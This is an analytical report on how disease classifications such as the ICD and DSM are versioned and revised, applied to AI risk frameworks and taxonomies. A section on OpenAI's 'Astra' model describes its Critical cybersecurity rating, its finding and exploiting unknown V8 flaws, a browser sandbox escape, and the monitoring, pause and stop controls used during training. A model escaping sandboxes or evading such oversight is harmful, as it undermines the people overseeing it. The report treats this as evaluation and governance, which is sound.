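| February 2020 | WHO activates U07.1 for the new disease |
| March 2020 | WHO approves U07.2, for cases without laboratory confirmation, with immediate effect |
| April 2020 | WHO publishes guidelines for certifying and coding COVID-19 deaths |
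| September 2020 | WHO adds codes for a past infection, for post-COVID-19 condition and for a related inflammatory syndrome |
| January 2021 | WHO adds codes for vaccination and for adverse reactions to a vaccine |

Most of these dates come from WHO's *Emergency use ICD codes for COVID-19 disease outbreak* (2024). It dates the first two codes to February, but the official record of the second, WHO's *Addition of code for Suspected COVID-19* (2020), dates it to March.

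Doctors use U07.1 when a laboratory test has confirmed COVID-19, and U07.2 when they diagnose it from symptoms or known contacts but a test is inconclusive or unavailable. With a single code, a hospital that had run out of tests would have had to record its patients as confirmed cases or file them under some other disease. The separate codes also let statisticians report confirmed cases alone or include suspected ones.

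WHO later had to correct some details. In March 2020 it assigned a diagnosis of "COVID-19" with no mention of a test to U07.2. The NHS's list now has it under U07.1, so the same words on a record could get different codes depending on which version the coder used.

National additions to the ICD caused another difficulty. According to *Syndromic surveillance*, a study of France's first COVID-19 wave, the French agency for hospital information created its own subdivisions of U07.1 in March. One of them, U07.11, was for patients who had respiratory symptoms but in whom the virus had not been identified. Anyone who shortened the French codes to four characters would have counted these patients as confirmed cases.

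On February 20, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced in *New ICD-10-CM code for the 2019 Novel Coronavirus* (2020) that the new code would be added to ICD-10-CM, the American adaptation of ICD-10 for recording illness, in the next regular update in October. On March 18, a week after WHO had declared a pandemic, CDC brought the date forward to April 1. In its March notice, CDC called this off-cycle update "unprecedented" and relied on emergency powers.

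Before April 2020, American doctors often used an older coronavirus code, B97.29. *Use of and Comorbidities Associated With Diagnostic Codes for COVID-19* examined insurance claims for almost 19 million patients from January to September 2020. Hospitals soon dropped the old code, but some other health professionals kept using it. A researcher who searched only for the new code, U07.1, after April 1 would have missed 9,714 patients, or 3.4% of those with either code. That is a small loss for a change made with two weeks' notice, and researchers can recover most of it by searching for both codes.

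The reserve codes let WHO provide a usable code within weeks, but the American update rules would have kept it out of insurance claims until October. An emergency procedure therefore has to cover the organisations that use a classification as well as the one that publishes it.

### Late adoption in the United States

The American move to ICD-10 shows how long adoption can take without an emergency. WHO's edition took effect in 1993. As the law firm Fox Rothschild (2014) recounts, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced in 2009 that American providers would have to use ICD-10 codes for diagnoses from October 1, 2013. In 2012 it postponed the date by a year because many organisations lacked the resources or were not ready. In 2014 Congress barred any switch before October 2015. That August, HHS (2014) set the final date of October 1, 2015, and required everyone to keep using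 ICD-9 codes until then.

The United States had coded deaths by ICD-10 since 1999, so for more than sixteen years its death statistics and hospital records followed different editions. Researchers tracing patients from hospital admission to death certificate had to translate between them. The postponements presumably also hurt the organisations that had prepared on time, since they had trained staff in codes they could not yet use.

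The United States may be equally slow to adopt ICD-11. In May 2024, NCVHS (2024), the committee that advises the government on health statistics, urged HHS to immediately put one office in charge of coordinating the use of ICD-11 for recording illness. HHS (2024) replied that October, thanking the committee and acknowledging the value of coordination. By then ICD-11 had been in effect internationally for almost three years.

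WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation* (2025) says that countries may keep using ICD-10 for as long as they need it, without penalty. The 132 countries that WHO counts as implementing ICD-11 include some at an early stage. WHO stopped maintaining ICD-10 in 2018, but it would still issue emergency codes for both editions in a new pandemic. This is sensible because a hospital still using ICD-10 would have little use for a code that existed only in ICD-11.

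### The DSM as a living document

Editions of the DSM, including text revisions, have appeared six to sixteen years apart. The 2026 roadmap would replace periodic editions with an online manual that the American Psychiatric Association could update as research progressed, as often as once a year.

One objection to frequent revision is that a study might begin under one set of criteria and end under another. For example, when prolonged grief disorder became a full diagnosis in March 2022, the new criteria required fewer symptoms than the provisional ones had. If researchers had enrolled bereaved people in 2020 and followed them for three years, some participants who did not qualify at the start would have qualified at the end without any change in their grief. Relatively few studies had this problem because nine years passed between the DSM-5 and its text revision, but most long studies would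 have it if the criteria changed every year.

Researchers could keep using the criteria they had at the start of a study, and many would. But their findings would then describe a diagnosis that doctors no longer used, and someone combining ten studies from ten years might have to deal with ten definitions. Insurers and courts can't keep using old criteria, because they need to know whether a person has the disorder now.

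The objection has less force if only some parts of the manual change quickly, and the roadmap's proposed structure would allow this. The American Psychiatric Association describes an assessment with four parts: the patient's circumstances and functioning, biological factors, the diagnosis, and symptoms that occur across many disorders. Researchers are learning quickly about genetics, brain imaging and markers of inflammation in the blood. The association could update the section on biological factors every year without changing who is diagnosed with depression, as long as these factors were not part of the criteria. It could then revise the criteria much less often. However, the committee hopes that some diagnoses will eventually be based on biology, and a new biological finding could then change who qualifies.

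### AI frameworks and model releases

AI companies release models far more often than medicine produces new editions. The table sets the changes to OpenAI's frameworks beside events involving its models:

| Date | Framework | Models |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | First version of the Preparedness Framework | |
| 2024 to early 2025 | | GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 |
| April 15, 2025 | Version 2 | |
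| April 16, 2025 | | o3 and o4-mini |
| June 2025 | | Models approach the High threshold for biology |
| February 2026 | | First model that OpenAI treats as High for cybersecurity |
| May 2026 | Separate Frontier Governance Framework | |
| August 7, 2026 | | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical for cybersecurity |
| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will revise the Preparedness Framework | |
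| September 1, 2026 | | OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical |

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lasted sixteen months. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists six releases from that period for which the company published results, roughly one every two and a half months. Version 2 was still in use in November 2026, nineteen months after it came out. Anthropic has changed its policy more often, with nine versions in just over three years. Google DeepMind's framework dates from May 2024, and the company announced changes to it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, at intervals of seven to nine months.

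These intervals are not obviously too long or too short. A long interval lets outsiders compare several models under the same rules, but the rules may not cover what the newest models can do. The timing of version 2 is easier to criticise. OpenAI published it one day before the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first launch under the new framework (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI had presumably been working on both for some time, but outsiders had one day to examine the new rules before the company applied them. WHO allows at least six months for translating a change and three for telling users about it. AI companies do not need that long, but a few weeks would let outsiders find ambiguities before any result depends on them.

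OpenAI has set review schedules for both of its frameworks. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it promises to assess the text at least once every twelve months. Its legal department also considers whether an assessment is needed after events such as a change in the law, a jump in what models can do, or an incident elsewhere in the industry. If OpenAI makes a material update, it has to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

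In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, though a review need not change the text. It calls the framework a "living document", the same phrase the American Psychiatric Association uses for the next DSM. OpenAI also checks every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating, with exceptions when a model's abilities have not materially changed or a more capable model is due within a month. Together these rules resemble WHO's tiers, because OpenAI reviews facts about particular models more often than the framework.

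### The European Union's calendar

The EU's AI Act also sets a longer review cycle for larger changes. Under Article 112 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission must consider once a year whether to amend the list of high-risk uses and the list of banned practices. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on whether the high-risk list needs new areas, which would require an amendment to the Act. It must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

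Legislators set a separate timetable for the duties that follow from these lists, and then postponed part of it. Companies were originally due to comply with the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III from August 2, 2026. The amendments that came into force in July 2026 moved this date to December 2, 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery, they moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

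This resembles the American experience with ICD-10, where the rules existed long before the people who had to apply them were ready. The EU changed the date only weeks before the original deadline, so companies that had already prepared lost some of the benefit of doing so. Despite the delay, the Commission can still consider every year whether a use belongs in Annex III, and a company can find out well before the duties apply whether its product is on the list.

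### Astra and the summer of 2026

OpenAI's Astra model is a good test case for what happens when events move faster than a framework. In early August 2026, OpenAI spent a few days evaluating the model while it was still in development. On the evening of August 6, the company concluded that it could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

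OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold years before it had a model that might reach it, so the threshold worked rather like WHO's empty codes. Nobody had to debate in August what "Critical" should mean or whether it required safeguards during development. The company told Axios about the finding the next day (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

The framework was much less specific about how to keep such a model under control during training. OpenAI had to work out many of those rules within weeks, partly because of the separate break-in at Hugging Face. In its August 18 post, OpenAI described a two-week pause for its latest models in reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. The company had also begun to monitor every use of Astra with tools. If the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts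 staff, who should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI published these rules in blog posts, not in a new version of the framework. It added more on November 18, setting out safeguards for research, internal use and external release, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. OpenAI now trains models without internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. To learn what a Critical rating requires, an outsider therefore has to read the framework and several later announcements.

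The tests also needed an emergency update. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known security flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in its training data. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did well on this version too, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a protected browser and took control of a protected operating system.

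On September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI said that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The speed is impressive, but by giving both conclusions in the same post, OpenAI left outsiders no time to examine the rating before it decided on the safeguards. It also held back the details of its safety tests, to be published in the system card at launch.

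The two announcements correspond roughly to U07.2 and U07.1, a suspected case followed by a confirmed one. OpenAI treats a threshold as reached when it cannot rule that out, which is cautious and reasonable. But a researcher who later counts Critical models will need to know which ones OpenAI had confirmed. AI companies could record "not ruled out" and "reached" as separate ratings, even if both require the same safeguards. Separate ratings would also have suited Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic rated below its research threshold while admitting that the threshold was becoming hard to rule out.

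### A possible timetable for AI

WHO's intervals of one, five and ten years are too long for AI companies, but its ordering could carry over. One possible timetable is:

| What changes | Regular schedule | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and examples that affect no result | At any time | At any time |
| Test tasks and finer subcategories | Every three months | At once, if a test no longer works |
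| Main categories and capability thresholds | Every year | Add a category or lower a threshold within days |
| Rules for grading tests and for deciding that a model has reached a threshold | Every two years | Correct errors only |

The intervals are judgements, but the release dates partly support them. At the pace of releases under OpenAI's first framework, a company would rate four or five models in a year and about nine in two years, enough to show a trend under one set of thresholds. If the company changed its thresholds every three months, it would often rate only one model under each version, and nobody could tell whether a new rating reflected the model or the new thresholds.

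The regular dates should be deadlines for a review, as in OpenAI's frameworks, and the company should be free to change nothing. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework was due for its yearly review by April 2026, two months after OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity and four months before Astra. The next threshold was Critical, so a reviewer would have had good reason to ask how OpenAI would train a model that reached it, though the review might not have foreseen everything that happened in August.

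Several kinds of event could justify a change between reviews:

- A developer cannot rule out that a model has reached the highest threshold in a category.
- A serious incident involves a danger that no category covers.
- Models score so highly on a test that it no longer distinguishes between them.
- Evaluators find that a model has probably seen a test's answers.

The first two could lead to a new category, a lower threshold or extra safeguards. The last two would allow a new test but not a new threshold, as with ExploitBench. A company should not use the emergency procedure to delete a category or raise a threshold, because a sudden danger is seldom a reason to monitor less. Those changes can wait for the yearly review, when outsiders have time to comment.

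Companies could also copy the ICD's reserve codes. A framework and the software that stores its results could include a few empty categories, and the framework could require the company to use one for any serious danger the existing list does not cover. Because an empty category has no threshold yet, the framework would also need to set minimum duties in advance, such as monitoring the model and reporting the first results. The category would be provisional, and the next yearly review would have to confirm, change or remove it. The shift of "COVID-19" from U07.2 to U07.1 suggests that definitions written in a hurry will need this review.

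An organization could abuse an emergency procedure by calling every change an emergency. WHO has limited this by using its reserve codes for only a few conditions, but it also benefits from a public signal. CSAC met the day after WHO declared an international emergency, so everybody could see why. At OpenAI, the legal department considers whether events call for an early assessment of the Frontier Governance Framework, so outsiders may never learn that it considered an early assessment and decided against it. A better trigger would be an incident serious enough that California's law requires the company to report it. The company would still make the first judgement about whether an incident was reportable, but it would be applying a legal definition it had not written.

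## Keeping the meaning of a category fixed between versions

A timetable limits how often a category changes, but each change can still make old figures hard to compare with new ones. For example, broadening a category can raise its count even if nothing else has changed. WHO tries to prevent this in ICD-11 by separating a disease's identity from its name and code, and by restricting what editors may do to a category already in use. A few AI risk lists have adopted some of these methods, and the Eticas taxonomy has gone furthest.

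### The Foundation and the lists drawn from it

WHO calls the database of terms behind ICD-11 the Foundation. Harrison and colleagues put its size at about 80,000 entries, plus 40,000 synonyms. The entries range in breadth from "injury of the arm" to "laceration of the skin of the thumb". Editors update the Foundation continuously, but coders work from a fixed list that WHO draws from it for each release.

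To make that list, WHO decides which entries to include, how finely to divide them and where to put each one. WHO has drawn other lists from the same database, including one for dermatology and one for primary care. Skin specialists can therefore use far more categories than a national death register needs. Because the lists share their entries, statisticians can translate between them reliably.

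In the statistical list, each disease has exactly one parent, the broader group it counts towards, but in the Foundation it can have several. Stroke now counts towards the neurology chapter, but it also appears in the circulatory chapter, where ICD-10 had it, with a note that its main location is elsewhere. A researcher who wants a circulatory total comparable with the old one can use this second link to add stroke back.

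Every entry in ICD-11 has a stable identifier, a web address ending in an arbitrary number, such as 1630407678 for neoplasms (tumours). Codes, by contrast, show where a disease belongs in the classification. The C in CA40.04, the code for pneumonia caused by *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, stands for chapter 12, on the respiratory system. If WHO moved this pneumonia to the chapter on infections, the disease would need a new code but could keep its identifier.

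A disease can also gain a code and keep the same identifier. If WHO first accepted the newly described encephalitis only as an index term and later gave it its own category, a hospital that had stored the identifiers could extend the new category's figures to earlier years. If a disease becomes very rare, WHO can take away its code and direct coders to a broader category, but researchers can still trace the disease by its identifier.

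### Rules that protect old figures

Under WHO's maintenance rules, a proposer may request a new title for a category, but WHO will reject one that changes the category's meaning. If the concept is out of date, the proposer has to ask WHO to delete it, add a new one, or both. For example, if researchers found that a category covered two unrelated diseases, WHO would retire it and add two new categories rather than narrow the old one to a single disease. The old figures would then still describe what coders were counting at the time.

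"Delete" is slightly misleading. WHO removes entries that were errors, but it keeps obsolete ones because some people may still be using them and they help match old data to new.

WHO also cannot insert a new category between two existing ones, because existing codes must stay the same until the next full revision. New categories go at the end of their group, just before the residual categories. This will gradually make the order of the list less logical, but that is a minor drawback compared with the benefit of stable codes.

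Each release has a version identifier, which countries report along with their codes, and WHO supplies transition tables showing what changed. The identifier is useful even when every category keeps its meaning. If a country reports no cases of the new encephalitis in a given year, the disease may have been absent, or the country may have been using a release without a category for it. WHO also expects anyone who publishes ICD data to explain how they collected and modified it, so readers can judge whether the figures are comparable.

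These rules apply to updates. A full revision can change much more, but WHO also tried to keep the most important categories intact in ICD-11. Harrison and colleagues give the example of heart attacks. The main category has the same name and scope as in ICD-10, so the total number of heart attacks should remain comparable between versions. ICD-10 divided heart attacks into subcategories by the part of the heart muscle affected, whereas ICD-11 divides them by whether a heart tracing shows a pattern known as ST elevation. Coders can still record the affected part with an additional code.

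WHO classes each type of change by its potential effect on the statistics:

| Potential effect | Type of change |
|---|---|
| Major | Deleting an entry; changing its main parent; adding or removing a compulsory combination of codes; changing a coding rule in a way that affects the data |
| Major or minor | Adding an entry; giving an entry its own code or taking the code away |
| Minor | Adding or removing a synonym, or an exclusion (a note that a condition belongs elsewhere) |
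| Major, minor or none | Changing a title or a short description |
| None | Correcting a typing error; changing the longer background description; adding or removing text without altering the meaning; changing a secondary parent; clarifying a rule |

A new title can have a major effect even though WHO forbids titles that alter the meaning. WHO does not explain why, but one possible reason is that coders partly go by titles. If a category gets a clearer title, coders could start using it for cases they used to file in a neighbouring category, even though the definition is the same. Adding a synonym to the index can have a similar effect, because coders who look up that term are then sent to a particular category, and some of their cases may previously have gone elsewhere.

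### "Other" and "unspecified"

ICD-11 has two kinds of residual category. Coders use "other specified" when the doctor has named a condition that has no category of its own, and "unspecified" when the record lacks the detail needed to choose a category. "Other specified" codes usually end in Y and "unspecified" codes in Z. For example, DA63.Z is the code for a duodenal ulcer when the record gives no further detail.

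The distinction helps editors decide whether the list needs to change. Suppose that "other specified" grows from 4% to 12% of the cases in a group over three years, while "unspecified" stays at 5%. Doctors are still recording enough detail, so the list is probably missing something. An editor can then check the identifiers or the doctors' own words to see what the additional cases are. If most are the same disease, it may deserve a category, but if they are fifty different diseases, a new category for any one of them would do little good. Growth in "unspecified" more likely means that the records have got worse, which new categories would not fix.

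Residual categories are an exception to the rule about fixed meaning. "Other specified" covers whatever the named categories leave out, so its contents change whenever WHO adds a named category beside it. Anyone comparing "other" across two releases therefore has to add back the categories that WHO split off in between. Harrison and colleagues note that residuals are not part of the Foundation and make sense only within a particular list. They also have no number of their own in WHO's online browser, where the address for DA63.Z is the number for duodenal ulcer followed by the word "unspecified".

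"Unspecified" categories also help keep the meaning of the named ones fixed. Coders once assumed that an aortic aneurysm was due to syphilis if the doctor gave no cause. A later revision dropped this assumption, which would have reduced the recorded number of syphilitic aneurysms even if nothing had changed among patients or doctors. ICD-11 usually puts a term recorded without detail in an "unspecified" category, so that later researchers can make their own assumptions about it.

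AI incident databases can use residual categories in much the same way, since incidents happen whether or not anyone has a category for them. Safety benchmarks mostly cannot, because their designers write the prompts for each category in advance, so every prompt already has a category. A model's scores on the listed hazards therefore don't show whether the benchmark has left one out.

### National modifications

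Countries often need details that the international list lacks, such as those used to set hospital payments, so they make national versions. Harrison and colleagues point out that under ICD-10, these versions came to differ in structure and meaning. France, for example, subdivided the code for confirmed COVID-19 and included unconfirmed cases under it.

ICD-11 has stricter rules. A country should ask WHO to add the detail to the international version, ideally before using it at home. If a government cannot wait, it can use a special procedure, but its modification must still not conflict with the Foundation or affect the international statistics. When WHO changes the international version, the country has to adopt the change as soon as possible.

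WHO's example of uncontrolled type 1 diabetes illustrates a compatible modification. Type 1 diabetes has the code 5A10, and a country could create 5A10.1 for the uncontrolled form. Unlike with the French code, every patient with the longer code also belongs under the shorter one, so a statistician can cut off the last digit and get the correct international figure.

AI companies could apply the same test when they adapt a shared list. The EU's Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as a risk, and a company could divide it into, say, political and commercial manipulation. But if the company also counted ordinary persuasive writing in the category, its total would no longer be comparable with other companies' totals.

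### Identifiers and redirects in the Eticas taxonomy

Most AI risk taxonomies are not set up for this kind of maintenance. Golpayegani and colleagues say that most do not follow the principles of Linked Open Data, a way of publishing information that gives each concept a web address so that other people's software can refer to it.

The Eticas taxonomy is an exception. Version 3.0.0, which Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe in a draft of July 2026, has 10 active categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories. Since version 1.0, Eticas has promised to keep each concept's web address stable. It publishes part of the taxonomy in SKOS, a standard format for vocabularies that software can read. It has retired 33 concepts, about one for every three that are active, and redirects their old addresses so that links in earlier audit reports still work.

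In version 3.0.0, Eticas merged "PII leakage" with another category for leaks of confidential information. It also added a fourth way leaks can happen, which is the extraction of a system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message). The combined category, "sensitive information leakage", has its own identifier. This largely follows WHO's rule, since Eticas retired the narrow concept and created a broader one instead of extending the old identifier to cover both.

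The redirect is less satisfactory because a reader who follows the old address from an earlier report arrives at a definition that includes trade secrets, although the auditor may have tested only for email addresses. Galdon Clavell and colleagues avoid this mistake with their own GPT-4 result by recording the taxonomy version with it, but a reader of someone else's report might not notice that the definition has changed. It would be safer for the old address to lead to a short page with the original definition, the version in which Eticas retired it and a link to the broader successor. Eticas keeps retired concepts, but according to its description of version 1.4.0, they are in an internal edition that outsiders cannot browse.

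Eticas's identifiers are also words, such as "pii-leakage", whereas WHO uses meaningless numbers. Words are easier for an auditor to read, but they go out of date. Even if Eticas had changed only the category's name, it would have had to either keep an identifier that no longer matched the name or give an unchanged concept a new identifier.

The taxonomy's links to other schemes are more careful than its redirects. Eticas has mapped it to 18 outside frameworks and gives each link one of five grades:

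- exact: the two concepts are equivalent
- close: they are nearly so
- broad: the outside concept is wider
- narrow: the outside concept covers less
- related: they are connected, but neither contains the other

Galdon Clavell and colleagues list ten links between the subcategory on worse outcomes for protected groups and eight frameworks. Nine are close, one is broad and none is exact. They explain that strict equivalence would often be false. For example, a clause in the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to carry out impact assessments, which are activities rather than harms. They also prefer admitting a gap to claiming a weak match, so they say that the taxonomy does not cover copyright and patents.

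Without such grades in a crosswalk, people would be more likely to treat a result under one scheme as a result under another. Eticas says the public edition of version 1.4.0 left the grades out. The public pages of version 3.0.0 highlight the strongest matches, but the full details stay in the internal edition. Eticas sells audits, so it has a commercial reason to keep some of its work private, but the grades would be more useful if everybody could see them. Its auditors maintain the links by hand, and a link can become wrong when either scheme changes, so the crosswalk should include the version numbers of both.

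### The MIT repository and the AI Incident Database

The MIT AI Risk Repository has numbered releases, which the MIT AI Risk Repository's *December 2025 Update* (2025) summarises:

| Version | Date | Frameworks added | Risk categories added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | about 770 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | about 300 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | about 600 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | about 200 |

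The additions come to about 1,870 categories, but the announcement gives a total of just over 1,700. Rounding, removals or mergers could explain most of the difference, but the cause is unclear because the announcement describes only what each version added. A general description elsewhere on the same page still gives a total of more than 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks, the number of frameworks in version 3.

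The repository is still just as useful for its main purpose of helping people find and compare what others have written about AI risk. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that it keeps each source's categories separate even when two sources mean the same thing. Its growth therefore shows that people have published more lists, not that AI has become more dangerous. But a researcher moving a classification from version 2 to version 4 would need to know which entries were changed or retired, as well as which are new.

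The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, accepts taxonomies from outside organisations and applies them to its incidents. Its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) says that categories should have unique identifiers, a format that software can read and, ideally, a way to map them to other major incident taxonomies. Definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes about where an incident belongs. The policy also favours organisations that intend to maintain their taxonomy and keep classifying new incidents.

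These are sensible conditions for admitting a taxonomy, but the policy has no rule for when an organisation later changes its taxonomy. The organisation could broaden a category, keep its identifier and apply the new definition only to new incidents. A rule requiring a new identifier whenever a category's meaning changes could prevent this. Unlike an ordinary table of statistics, the database keeps the incident reports available, so somebody can reclassify old incidents if a taxonomy changes.

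Separating the parts of a scheme can also reduce the number of changes that affect old results. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) proposes a taxonomy that keeps legal requirements, risks, controls and evidence in separate layers. When legislators postpone a deadline, as the EU did in July 2026, an editor can update the legal layer without changing the list of risks.

In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) use numbered identifiers so that they can add categories without changing the software that runs their tests. But each subcategory's identifier begins with its category's number, so if they moved a subcategory, they would have to change its identifier or leave it with a misleading one. WHO's ICD codes have the same weakness, which is why WHO's permanent identifiers don't indicate where a disease sits in the classification.

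### Sorting six changes to an AI risk list

Eticas numbers its releases by semantic versioning, a software convention in which a number such as 3.0.0 gives the major version, the minor version and the patch, in that order. Software developers raise the major number to warn users that a new release may break programs that relied on the old one. Eticas raises it for structural changes that affect identifiers. It raises the minor number for new categories, new links to other frameworks and additions to the data format, and the patch number for refinements to definitions.

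That rule suits programmers, who need to know whether their links will still work. People who compare results need a different one. For them, a release should be major if the same cases could now receive a different rating or change the count in an existing named category. It should be minor if it adds detail but leaves those ratings and counts alone, and a patch if it does neither. Six plausible changes would then sort as follows:

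| Change | Release | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rename "Cyber offence" as "Offensive cyber operations", with the same definition | Patch | The same cases count as before |
| Divide "Fraud" into "Impersonation" and "Other fraud" | Minor | The two parts add up to the old category |
| Add "Emotional dependence on chatbots", which graders used to file under "Other" | Minor | Only "Other" loses cases, and users can add them back |
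| Extend "Fraud" to include failed attempts | Major | More cases count, so the broader concept needs a new identifier |
| Move "Sexual deepfakes" from "Sexual content" to "Privacy" | Major | Its own count stays the same, but the totals for both parent categories change |
| Lower the leak rate that earns the worst severity score from 60% to 50% | Major | The same model can get a worse score |

The severity example uses Eticas's actual cut-off for models that reveal personal data from a conversation. The early GPT-4 had a leak rate of 51% and received a severity of 4 out of 5. With a cut-off of 50%, the same result would have received a 5. Eticas keeps these cut-offs in its auditing method, outside the taxonomy, so it could change one without issuing a new version of the taxonomy. The grading rules therefore need their own version number.

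Under Eticas's rule, extending "Fraud" could count as a patch, because an editor might well call it a refinement of the definition. This is the most dangerous of the six changes to mislabel. Readers can easily spot a moved category, but few will compare two definitions word by word when only the last digit of the version number has changed.

If a strict rule made every clarification a major release, however, editors might leave ambiguous definitions alone, or issue so many major releases that no category kept its history for long. Anthropic's clarification of what "progress" meant in its research threshold was clearly worth making. A clarification like this can be a patch if nobody has yet rated a model under the other reading. When people have already used the category, the editor can ask graders to reclassify a sample of old cases under the new wording. If more cases change classification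 than the graders' ordinary disagreements would explain, the release is major.

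## Measuring how a revision changes the statistics

Asking graders to reclassify a sample of old cases is a small version of what statistical offices have long done with death certificates. When a country adopts a new edition of the ICD, its statisticians classify a set of deaths under both the old and new editions, which is called double coding or bridge coding. Both counts cover the same deaths, so any difference between them comes from the revision and not from a change in what people die of. Researchers can use a transition table to see which categories changed, but they need double coding to find out how many deaths moved between categories.

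### Classifying the same deaths twice

American statisticians have published studies of this kind since at least the fifth revision. For the move to ICD-10, Anderson and colleagues used software to apply the new codes and selection rules to death certificates from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes. The software could not process about a fifth of them, often because the cause was rare or the wording unfamiliar. Coders had processed only 13,703 of these by hand when the first results came out. The study therefore covers 1,852,671 of the year's 2,314,690 deaths, or 80%, and gives no results for causes that the missing certificates affected badly, such as deaths in childbirth.

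For each cause, Anderson and colleagues calculated a comparability ratio:

C = D₁₀ / D₉

Here D₁₀ is the number of deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10, and D₉ is the number assigned under ICD-9. A ratio of 1.20 means that ICD-10 assigns 20% more deaths to the cause than ICD-9 did.

Comparing two revisions requires equivalent headings as well as the same deaths. The US list for ICD-9 had a single heading for accidents and the adverse effects of medical care, while the list for ICD-10 separated them. Dividing the new accident figure by the old one would have shown a fall simply because the new figure excluded adverse effects. Anderson and colleagues avoided this by working out which ICD-9 codes corresponded to each heading on the new list.

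These are some of the results:

| Cause of death | Deaths under ICD-9 | Deaths under ICD-10 | Comparability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.6982 |
| Heart disease | 624,405 | 615,564 | 0.9858 |
| Septicaemia (blood poisoning) | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.1949 |
| Kidney disease | 20,242 | 24,939 | 1.2320 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.5536 |

The final ratios, which CDC's *Comparability ratio* lists, are similar. They include 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia and 1.5812 for Alzheimer's disease.

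Deaths attributed to pneumonia fell by nearly a third between ICD-9 and ICD-10 because the rules for choosing the underlying cause changed. A death certificate has a second part, where the doctor lists conditions that contributed to the death but did not belong to the main sequence. If a man dies of pneumonia six weeks after being injured in an accident, the doctor might write pneumonia in the first part and the injury in the second. Under ICD-9, the coder would choose pneumonia, because an injury took precedence only if it had happened less than four weeks before the death. Under ICD-10, the coder treats the pneumonia as a consequence of the injury and chooses the accident.

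ICD-10 applies the same reasoning when pneumonia follows many other conditions, including heart disease, stroke, cancer and chronic lung disease. Most of the deaths no longer assigned to pneumonia moved to these categories. The new rule hardly affected influenza, which had a ratio of 1.01 when Anderson and colleagues counted it separately.

More deaths were attributed to Alzheimer's disease under ICD-10 because its definition became looser. Under ICD-9, a doctor had to give a definite diagnosis, and coders put phrases such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" under presenile dementia. Under ICD-10, any mention of Alzheimer's counts. The kidney category grew mainly because ICD-10 counts end-stage renal disease as kidney failure, whereas ICD-9 put it among unspecified kidney disorders. The septicaemia category grew because it took in some deaths previously coded as pneumonia and others coded as septic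 shock, which ICD-9 listed among ill-defined symptoms.

Heart disease has the ratio closest to 1 in the table, but the category is so large that its net loss of 8,841 deaths exceeds the combined gains of septicaemia and kidney disease. The loss occurred mainly because coders now ignore "cardiac arrest" when the certificate gives a more specific cause. A reader who looks only for unusual ratios could miss a change of this size.

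The revision also changed the list of leading causes of death. When the same 1996 deaths were classified under ICD-10 instead of ICD-9, Alzheimer's disease entered the top ten, in eighth place, and chronic liver disease dropped out.

Double coding can also reveal mistakes. The software had wrongly filed some deaths from viral hepatitis and tuberculosis under the after-effects of those diseases, which the statisticians planned to correct in the final figures for 1999. Another problem was that ICD-10 required a certificate to state that a vehicle was a motor vehicle, and the ratio for motor vehicle accidents was only 0.85. The United States decided to count an accident on a road or highway as a motor vehicle accident unless the certificate indicated otherwise, which raised the ratio to 0.98.

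### Adjusting the pneumonia figures

To compare an old figure with a new one, a researcher multiplies the old figure by the comparability ratio. In 1998, the last year of ICD-9 coding, the United States recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia. The preliminary figure for 1999, the first year of ICD-10, was 63,686. This looks like a fall of 28,185 deaths, or 30.7%.

The adjusted figure for 1998 is 91,871 × 0.6982, or 64,144. This is roughly how many deaths coders would have assigned to the category under ICD-10. The remaining fall is 64,144 − 63,686 = 458 deaths, or 0.7%, so the revision accounts for more than 98% of the apparent improvement.

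| | 1998, ICD-9 | 1998, adjusted | 1999, ICD-10 | Raw change | Change after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 91,871 | 64,144 | 63,686 | −30.7% | −0.7% |
| Age-adjusted deaths per 100,000 people | 34.6 | 24.2 | 23.5 | −32.1% | −2.9% |

The age-adjusted rate fell a little more than the number of deaths did because it allows for changes in the size and age of the population.

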